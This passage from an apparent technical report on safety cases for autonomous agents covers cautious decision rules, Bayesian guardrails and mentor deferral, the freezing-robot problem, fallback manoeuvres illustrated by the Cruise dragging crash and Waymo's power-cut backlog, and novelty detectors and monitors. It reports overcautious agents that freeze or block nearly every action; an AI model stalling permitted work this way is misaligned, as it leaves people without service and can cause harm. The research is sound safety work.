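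Averaging across theories uses all the evidence, but it can give too little weight to a correct minority view. Guarding against the most alarming theory avoids that problem, but it lets any far-fetched theory determine what the agent does. Much of the research on cautious agents is about how to compromise between these two rules.

### Doubt about the goal

An agent can also be wrong about what its designers want. Engineers often specify a learning agent's goal with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer whose robot must cross lawns and dirt paths to reach a target. She rewards the robot for arriving and penalizes it for driving on grass, but doesn't consider that there might be lava. If the robot takes her formula literally, its score for lava is arbitrary and it may drive into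 the lava.

Their method treats the formula as evidence about what the engineer wanted. It assumes that she probably chose a formula that would produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If *w* is a candidate for the true reward, expressed as a list of weights for features such as grass and lava, then its probability given the formula she wrote is proportional to

P(*w*) × exp(*b* × *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*).

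P(*w*) is the probability of the candidate before the robot sees the formula, and *b* measures how competent the designer is. *φ* lists how much of each feature the robot would meet if it followed her formula in the training environment, so *w*·*φ* is the true value of that behaviour. *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well the other formulas she could have written would have done.

The training environment contained no lava, so the weight on lava affects none of these terms except P(*w*). The robot can therefore learn a good deal about grass from her formula, but nothing about lava. It then draws a sample of candidate rewards and chooses the path whose lowest score across them is highest. Since some candidates penalise lava heavily, the robot goes round the lava.

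Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. Robots that used the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the engineer's formula literally. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square, and the method still steered it away. Results were worse when the formula relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and the target. Such a classifier has to label lava as one of those three, and there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava square as the target.

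The method works only if the candidates include something close to the true reward. If the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and every candidate was a weighted sum of those amounts, probably none of them would match what the engineer wanted. The researchers also acknowledge that worst-case planning makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would avoid a pot of gold that nobody had told it about, just as it avoids unexpected lava.

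### Doubt about the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) takes a similar approach to an agent's beliefs about its environment. The agent has a set of world-models, each predicting what it will observe and how much reward it will receive after any series of actions. Each model has a starting weight, which the agent updates as it makes observations. At every step, the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps the most probable ones, adding models until their combined weight exceeds a share *β* of the total. It then follows the policy that has the highest expected reward in the least favourable of those models. With the two theories about the object in the road, a *β* of 85 percent would keep only the likelier one and the car would slow, while a *β* of 95 percent would keep both and the car would stop.

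The agent can also defer to a mentor, either a person or an existing policy known to be safe. It defers when its beliefs suggest that the mentor could get much more reward, or when every action has a worst-case value of zero.

Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. Take any such event, subject to a technical limit on how much computation it takes to tell whether it has happened. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

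1 − (1 − *β*) / *w*₀,

where *w*₀ is the starting weight of one particular model. That model is a copy of the real world in which all reward stops forever once the event happens. Until then the copy and the real world behave identically, so no observation can count against the copy without counting equally against the truth. If *β* is high enough, the copy always remains among the models that the agent keeps. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or turns to the mentor.

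This result is valuable for novel situations because nobody has to describe the event in advance. But if *w*₀ is one in a million, a 99 percent assurance requires a *β* of 99.999999 percent. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a period first could raise the relevant weight considerably.

They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero, but they don't bound how long either takes. All the results assume that the agent's models of the world include the true one and that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. This assumption is mild if the set contains every model that a computer could in principle run, but then no real machine can do the calculations. Engineers who cut the set down to something a car could handle would have to show that it still contained the true world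 and policy.

### Checking each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping caution separate from the agent's pursuit of its goal. A guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. This in effect caps the probability of harm when that probability is itself uncertain.

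Suppose several theories fit the data and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm among them can't be lower than the true theory's estimate, so it is a safe one to use. To keep implausible theories from setting the estimate, the guardrail ranks theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction *k* of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If *k* is less than *δ* times the starting weight of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is never below the true probability of harm for any action at any step, even if the data change over time. A simpler version uses only the theory with the greatest product of weight and predicted harm, but it requires independent observations, and its guarantee takes effect only after an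 unknown number of them.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones set each lever's average payout, and the machine exploded if any payout exceeded a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls. With *k* near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. With *k* near zero, it rejected almost everything, and the agent survived but earned little. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

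The 1,024 possible lists all had equal starting weight, so a 95 percent guarantee would need *k* to be below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore seems to hold only at settings where the guardrail blocked nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution first among the problems still to solve.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in any cap on the risk of a single action. With the cap at 10 percent, the agent often died even when the guardrail used the true theory. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 percent risk together carry a 93 percent chance of disaster. A car makes many more decisions than that on a short trip, so the cap on each one has to be far stricter than the risk the safety case allows for the whole trip.

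As with the other two methods, the guarantee fails if the true theory is not on the list, which means its starting weight is zero. A novel situation may be one that no theory on the list covers. Suppose the object in the road is a leaking container of fuel. Stopping beside it might be the worst choice, but an agent whose theories cover only debris and people will treat stopping as the cautious choice. Adding a theory in which something unspecified may go wrong after any action would hardly help the agent choose, since it would make every action look equally bad.

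### Does caution lead to inaction?

Robotics researchers call this outcome the freezing robot problem. Under the original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), the robot stops when a crowd is so complex that the planner "decides that all forward paths are unsafe". *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause, which is that the robot predicts such a wide range of possible movements for each pedestrian that together the ranges cover all the space in front of it.

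Milder forms of freezing appear well before a robot stops completely. A car may creep across a junction, for example. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites one case in which performance fell threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot that keeps planning and never moves, because at each moment it rates waiting as slightly better than committing to either of two routes, and it never accounts for the total delay.

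The example of the object in the road can produce a similar deadlock. If the probability that the object is a person rises to 6 percent, the 5 percent cap rules out continuing, slowing and stopping, but a moving car has to do something. A design with a cap therefore needs another rule for when no action passes, such as choosing the action with the least expected harm.

Part of the answer to the objection is that inaction belongs in the table with its own harms. The emergency stop scores 15 when a vehicle is close behind, and that figure is what keeps the expected-harm rule from stopping the car every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the same issue in their planner. Rewards have meaning only relative to some baseline, and if the designers fix the value of the robot's starting position at zero, a very uncertain robot will try to stay there. On a lawn that may be fine. On a motorway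 the designers would have given the most dangerous option a perfect score. (Whether a stop is safe enough to serve as a fallback depends on where the car is.)

Some freezing also comes from a poor model of the world, which changing the decision rule won't fix. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* notes that even perfect predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem if the planner ignores how people and robots make room for each other.

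### Looking again and asking for help

A cautious agent can also try to find out more. Suppose the car could ease off for half a second, at no risk to anyone behind, and learn what the object is. It would then continue past debris and stop for a person. Even if the delay raised the harm of stopping for a person from 1 to 10, the expected harm would be 0.2, compared with 1.01 for slowing and steering away at once. If the car mistook one person in ten for debris but never mistook debris for a person, the expected harm would be 0.38.

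Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, built a motion planner that lets a car put off a decision. When the car cannot tell whether another vehicle will cross its path, the planner plans a shared first stretch followed by two branches, weighted by how likely each is to be needed, and recalculates as more information arrives. Most planners of this type instead commit to going or yielding. During the shared stretch, the car must be able to make a full emergency stop, with a cap on the probability that the stop would fail. In road tests and simulations, the planner interacted better with other traffic and gave a more comfortable ride than planners that considered only one manoeuvre.

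Waiting only helps while there is room to wait, and the one-second pause by Uber's software in Tempe came too late for that.

An agent can also ask people questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by having the agent ask its designer to compare reward functions, choosing the comparisons from which it would learn most about the true goal. This method did substantially better than the original in test environments. Such questions could also keep the agent from missing the pot of gold, provided it asks about the gold before avoiding it.

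Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how often an agent needs to ask for help. In each of a series of situations, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. They first proved that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of situations, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor would have avoided one. This is because situations can fall into so many separate groups that an answer about one group doesn't help with the others. The agent has to guess in every group it hasn't asked about, and the small risks add up.

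Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Before acting, their agent asks the mentor for help unless it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar enough situation. Over a long enough period, both the risk of catastrophe it adds beyond the mentor's and the share of situations in which it asks approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

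This approach needs a class of policies that contains the mentor's, though not a list of theories that contains the true world. Its guaranteed bounds can also shrink very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the formulas imply that halving the bound on added risk takes about two million times as many steps, and halving the bound on the share of questions takes about four trillion times as many, ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent might do far better than these upper limits in practice, but a safety case can't rely on that without evidence.

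Asking a person also works only if they can answer in time. A software agent can often leave a file untouched while it waits for a reply, but a car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres every second, and a passenger who looks up from a book will need several seconds just to understand the question.

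## Choosing a fallback when stopping may not be safe

A driverless car that can't wait for an answer needs a fallback action that it can take by itself when it can no longer continue safely. This nearly always ends in a stop. In the earlier worked example, nearly half the harm came from fallbacks that went wrong, so the safety case has to justify the fallback as carefully as the normal driving.

### The minimal risk condition

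Engineers use "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a fallback should reach, and "minimal risk manoeuvre" for the driving that leads to it. J3016, a widely used vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, defines the condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk may be more than people would accept. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the minimal risk condition from a safe state, in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

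The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the SAE definition of "minimal risk condition", so that not every stop would qualify. He also wrote in December 2025 that the term might soon change to "mitigated risk condition".

The definition rests on the assumption that less motion means less risk. The reasoning, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues explain in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), is that a car that moves less interacts less with its surroundings, so it has fewer chances to hit something. That makes sense for a car whose sensors fail on a quiet street, but it assumes others can adapt to a stationary car. The paper's survey of public reports lists cases where they couldn't. In 2024 several driverless cars in Austin, Texas, pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including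 at a ramp. In 2026 one reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. The survey doesn't count the stops that went well, so it shows that stopping can do harm but not how often.

The assumption is easier to test if we split the harm from a fallback into two parts. Let *f* be, as before, the probability that the fallback causes harm. When the probabilities are small,

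*f* = *g* + *r* × *T*

where *g* is the probability that the manoeuvre itself causes harm, *r* is the probability of harm for each minute the car then stands there, and *T* is the number of minutes until it moves on or someone removes it. Harm includes harm to people elsewhere, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, cite an earlier proposal along these lines, which judges a stop by how often cars resort to it, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves it.

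Stopping quickly usually keeps *g* low but may leave the car where *r* is high. Driving on to a better place lowers *r* but raises *g*. Two incidents in San Francisco show what can go wrong with each part.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed what happened next from the car's data, and Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

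The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and finally stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency stop. In this case the software classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response, an outermost lane stop. It had calculated the point of impact from the object's tracked position just beforehand, when the lidar could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane.

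A second error made the car move. It was already in the outermost lane, where this response was supposed to end, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position. Exponent treated the misjudged side impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. It found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As in Tempe, the software seems to have worked as designed but with incorrect information about the scene.

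The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A camera on its left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never tracked or identified them. Her body resisted the car's movement enough to set off the traction control. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

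In this crash, the car was right to stop at first, and it would have done less harm if it had not then tried to reach a safer position. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane so quickly.

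The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a later crash that went differently. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo hit a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The child had minor injuries and had walked to the kerb herself, so the crash didn't test whether Waymo's system would notice a person under the car. But stopping and asking before moving is the order Koopman recommends.

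The Cruise crash also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to judge a fallback. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video at those meetings. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. The firm, which did not interview the regulators, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other things, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software could make a car pull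 over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many asked for confirmation at about the same time, which created a backlog, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

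Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But such a system can fail abruptly. For example, if 20 staff each clear a request every 30 seconds, they can handle 2,400 an hour. Cars rarely wait long at 2,000 requests an hour, but at 3,000 the backlog grows by 600 an hour.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
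|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 600 | 15 minutes |

The delays also outlast the surge. If requests fell to 1,800 an hour after the first 30 minutes, the staff would need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog.

Waiting cars can create more requests, too. Smith noticed in pictures from that day that some robotaxis were blocking others. If blocked cars pushed the number of requests up by 20 percent, from 3,000 to 3,600 an hour, the backlog would grow twice as fast. Before Waymo published its account, Smith had speculated that poor management of the queue might be making the delays worse. He also suggested that the power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or that the cars might be rejecting the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the overloaded queue explanation, though it doesn't give the number of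 requests or the length of the delays.

Each car's decision to ask may have been sensible, since a brief pause at a dark junction does little harm. But many cars met the same unusual situation at once, so *T* depended on how many others were also waiting. Testing the fallback one car at a time would not have revealed this problem. The safety case needs an estimate of the largest surge in requests that one event could cause, and a plan for what the cars do if the staff can't keep up.

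In the example, the company could cope with the surge by having 25 staff on duty instead of 20, or by cutting requests by a fifth. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added for safety. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage without the check, although Waymo doesn't say how many of those crossings a person had confirmed.

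Crowds can also strand a fleet. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. An electric car that waits too long can lose the ability to move. The mayor then called for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

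### How to choose and justify a fallback

The SACE guidance includes a procedure for keeping an agent safe outside its operating domain. Engineers first describe the conditions just beyond the domain and how they differ from those within it, though Hawkins and colleagues don't expect this description to be complete. A drone that a storm blows out to sea, for example, may have lost contact with its base and have only water to land on. The engineers then work out which of these conditions could be hazardous.

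Next, engineers model how the agent crosses the boundary of its domain. The model has four states, because the agent may be inside or outside the domain and may or may not be operating autonomously. The engineers then consider how each change from one state to another could go wrong.

| Before | After | Assessment in SACE |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Higher risk, which should not last |
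| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe if someone takes control successfully and in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Lower risk, but engineers must verify how the agent gets back |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe, because it ends the high-risk operation |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen |
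| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |

The fourth row seems too optimistic for a robotaxi. Ending autonomous operation makes a ship safer if the crew is ready to steer. In an empty car nobody can take the wheel, so the car either stops where it is or depends on someone far away. Even a ship can have trouble if it keeps handing control to the crew and taking it back as a channel widens and narrows.

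The engineers then choose what Hawkins and colleagues call a minimum risk strategy, which may be a single action or a set of behaviours. A satellite that loses contact with the ground may turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and listen for commands. A submersible that sinks below its permitted depth should rise again. A car that is outside its domain because of extreme weather can't change the weather, so it needs another strategy. If the agent has no one to hand over to, continuing autonomously outside the domain may even be the safest option. The engineers have to justify the strategy in writing and then verify that the agent carries it out.

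The justification should also identify who bears the remaining risk. Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers usually decide whether the risk from a driverless car is acceptable, while passengers and other road users bear it. Stopping in a traffic lane may protect the car's passengers and manufacturer while increasing the risk to people on a bus behind it or to someone waiting for a fire engine.

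### Handing over to a person

The strategy may include handing control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Drivers taking over an automated car have needed around 35 seconds to steer it steadily, and at 40 mph a car covers more than 600 metres in that time. A person assigned to watch the system will often fail to step in soon enough, as Uber's operator did in Tempe. People also lose skills they rarely use, yet most handovers come in difficult or unusual situations, when they need those skills most. A person who doesn't understand what the agent is doing may override a safe action and put the agent in danger. And if it isn't clear who is in control during the handover, the person and the agent may both act, or neither may.

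Kröger and Brettin note that a remote operator depends mainly on the stranded car's own sensors, which may have caused the problem or failed to detect it. The operator has to understand the scene, check whether the cause of the stop has gone, and decide whether the car should stay, rejoin the traffic or move to a better stopping place. One operator may also have several cars to look after. Under European Union rules, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is no longer present. The rules give little guidance on how an operator should make that decision, or what to do with a car whose fault persists. It isn't clear that requiring this confirmation would have kept the Cruise car in place, since its software did not count the first stop as a finished manoeuvre.

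To explore these decisions, Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 reasons why a car might stop, including equipment failures, conditions at the edge of the domain and events the designers hadn't considered. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they took five of these reasons and used a series of yes-or-no questions to trace what could happen next. In most cases, the car could reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Some sequences of events could also leave the operator with only two options, moving the car or leaving it where it was, both of them unacceptable. The researchers assigned no probabilities and did not test the results in simulation or on the road, so the exercise is better evidence of which decisions can arise than of how often they do.

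A person can also drive the car remotely, but that depends on the connection. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site it can't handle and lets a remote driver steer it through. If the connection fails halfway, the remote driver can no longer control the car, and the car's own system is outside the conditions it was designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be safe either. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated this response on an urban road with another vehicle following, and judged it unsafe under their assumptions.

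Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car could still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection, using a separate system built for that purpose. This is sensible because no company can guarantee a mobile network. But it rules out some of the places where remote help would be most useful, unless the separate system can handle them. They illustrate the idea with a use case but do not test a working system.

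Tandon and colleagues propose instead that cars cooperate more with the people around them, for example by recognising a police officer's gestures, following spoken instructions and accepting remote guidance. A car that could follow an instruction such as "move over there" might have cleared the way for the ambulance in Austin without waiting for a remote operator. But it would also need a way to determine whose instructions to follow, and it could misinterpret them. Their paper reviews research on these abilities and does not test a system that combines them.

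### Comparing the options

The best fallback depends partly on how long the car will have to wait. In an invented example, a car develops a fault in the traffic lane of a motorway. Stopping immediately has a 0.05 percent chance of causing harm, and each minute in the lane adds 0.02 percentage points. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder has a 0.2 percent chance of causing harm, because the fault might make the car swerve, but each minute there adds only 0.002 percentage points.

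| Minutes until help arrives | Risk of stopping in the lane | Risk of moving to the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 15 | 0.35% | 0.23% |
| 30 | 0.65% | 0.26% |

Stopping in the lane is better if help arrives within about eight minutes, and moving to the shoulder is better if it takes longer. The arrival time is unknown when the car has to choose. If the engineers expect help in 5 minutes and it takes 30, the risk in the lane more than quadruples, while the risk on the shoulder rises by only a quarter. This is a good reason to prefer the shoulder when the two risks are close, especially if a storm or a power cut could delay help for many cars at once.

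After a collision, the calculation must also include the chance that someone is under the car. With the same figures, staying in the lane for one more minute while a remote operator checks adds a risk of 0.02 percent. If the operator would always spot a trapped person, and the harms are equally serious, waiting is safer whenever the chance that moving would injure someone is above one in 5,000. On a city street, where traffic is slower, waiting would probably be even less risky.

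Continuing slowly can be safe if the car can still see far enough to stop. A car at speed *v* travels *v* × *t* before its brakes act and another *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, where *t* is the delay and *a* the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 4 m/s², a car that can see only 20 metres ahead can drive at up to about 24 mph and still stop for a stationary object. If it can see only 10 metres, the limit is about 16 mph. These speeds leave no margin for a wet road or for a child who runs out from the side. On a motorway, a car moving that slowly would be a hazard.

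| Fallback | Conditions that favour it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | The car has hit something or can't sense or steer reliably; traffic is slow and help is near | Another vehicle hits it, or it blocks people who need to pass |
| Pull over and stop | The car can tell what is around and under it; a clear place is close by | The manoeuvre causes harm, as in the Cruise crash |
| Return to the operating domain | The boundary is near and the agent knows a safe way back | Conditions have changed everywhere, so there is no way back |
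| Continue slowly | The remaining sensors cover the stopping distance; stopping nearby would be worse | The car drives in conditions for which there is little evidence |
| Ask for help | The agent can wait safely; the connection works and few others are asking | The answer comes late, or the person misjudges the scene |

An agent can combine these options, as Waymo's car did in Santa Monica. It can also have several fallbacks and choose one according to how much it can still do. Cruise used five levels. With a minor malfunction, a car could keep working until the end of its shift. At the next level, it could finish its trip under stricter limits and return to the depot. With a more serious malfunction, it would pull over. If it had lost part of its main driving system, it would slow down gradually and use a backup to avoid places such as junctions. After a total loss, it would stop quickly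 in its lane.

That scheme helps only if the car detects that something is wrong with it. When the Cruise car set off again with a woman underneath, it was not in any of these states. A set of fallbacks therefore also has to account for the car's surroundings and for gaps in its information about them. The engineers still need a decision rule for choosing among the fallbacks.

On some roads every fallback may be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest narrowing the operating domain to exclude places where a car could drive well but couldn't stop with an acceptable level of risk. A long tunnel without a hard shoulder might be one example. Engineers can sometimes prove that an acceptable fallback will remain available throughout a journey. Where they can't, the manufacturer may have to send the car by another route, even though it would probably have driven through the tunnel without trouble.

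## Detecting that a situation is new

Cruise's software detected the collision in San Francisco but not that the woman was under the car, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An agent can choose a suitable fallback, and start it in time, only if it recognises what is unusual about its situation. Engineers can give it checks that it is still inside its operating domain, and a novelty detector, which estimates whether the present situation differs from those in its design and training. Most agents need both, because a new situation can arise inside the domain, and a familiar one, such as heavy rain, may fall outside it.

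### Checking the boundary of the operating domain

An agent often can't measure the condition that defines the boundary of its operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose domain allows rain up to a certain intensity. Its automatic wipers have a rain sensor, so the engineers treat the boundary as reached when the wipers switch to high speed. This proxy is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

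Engineers can also build in a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a single limit of 12 km/h, which is simpler to check and leaves room for error. The margin must allow for delay too, because sensors report at intervals and noisy readings need averaging. A car at 40 mph that takes two seconds to detect that it has entered fog will have travelled 36 metres into it.

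When a reading fluctuates around the limit, the agent may switch rapidly between normal operation and its fallback. Engineers can prevent this by making the domain easier to leave than to re-enter. For example, the drone might land when the wind reaches 12 km/h and take off again only after several minutes below 10 km/h.

Some boundaries are vague or irregular. A farm robot that can work in rain but not snow has to tell when sleet has become snow. A system that looks for tumours may have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider an agent that approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case, the agent may recognise the boundary too early, too late, wrongly or not at all, or keep its conclusion for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated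 boundary, so engineers may also need simulation and analysis.

A car would need many of these checks. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tried to replace separate sensors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They showed four models 2,320 photographs of 232 kinds of road feature and condition, from lane markings to hail. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 73 percent. The researchers considered this too low for use on board, but good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight. Newer models would probably do better. Results also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o identified 40 percent when given a plain list of labels, and 73 percent when the researchers divided the task among five "expert" prompts with detailed reasoning instructions.

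### Detectors that learn what is familiar

Explicit checks cover only conditions that someone thought to specify. A novelty detector instead scores how unusual the current input is compared with data from normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Engineers can score how new a situation is by measuring the disagreement among several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models give similar answers where data are plentiful, but their answers can differ elsewhere because the data don't constrain them. However, because the models share training data, they can also make the same mistake in a new situation, and the score would then be low.

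Another score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. After training on familiar scenes, it usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error,

*e* = (1/*P*) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)², summed over all *P* pixel values,

where *xᵢ* is a value in the original image and *yᵢ* is the same value in the rebuilt one. Because this is an average over the whole image, a small object has little effect on it, even if the object is a child. Dusk changes every pixel and may raise the error much more.

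A world model learns how scenes normally change in response to the agent's actions, so it can detect problems that aren't visible in any single image. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built such a detector for a surgical robot. It scores how improbable the latest image is, given the previous images and the robot's commands. They tested it on two simulated tasks and two on a real robot, such as picking up a needle and pulling back tissue, using 80 successful runs and 320 failed runs that covered 20 types of failure.

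| Score | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the latest image under the world model | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Improbability of the image on its own | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Error in the world model's prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Verdict of a vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The image-based detectors used a camera on the robot's wrist. With a fixed camera, the best detector's rate fell from 95.6 to 46.2 percent, so the camera's position mattered as much as the choice of score. Disagreement among the three policies caught 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 that slipped in the gripper, presumably because the policies kept issuing similar commands. The vision-language model was small and received one image a second, so its poor result is weak evidence about larger models.

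The best detector also did better on failures induced by the researchers (98.7 percent) than on those that arose naturally (87.8 percent), which is a reason to distrust test cases invented by designers. It took about a second on average to raise the alarm after a failure began, but 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. The false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent is based on only two false alarms in 80 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 9 percent.

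### Does the action fit the scene?

A familiar object can dangerously mislead an autonomous vehicle when it appears in an unusual place. A car may mistake a stop sign printed on a billboard for a real one, and braking for it on a motorway may cause a collision. A fire hose lying across a road can look like flat debris. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to catch such mistakes. The model receives 2.5 seconds of video, chooses whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and compares its choice with what the car did.

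On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor detected 77.3 percent of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the right ones. The same model, prompted for a verdict in a single step, detected 53.6 percent, with 7.2 percent false alarms. In a variant of the two-step test, the monitor detected 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for the billboard, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous.

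It was also slow, with a median time per clip of 46.9 seconds in the variant. A car at 40 mph covers more than 800 metres in that time, so for now the method seems better suited to reviewing recordings than to stopping a car.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

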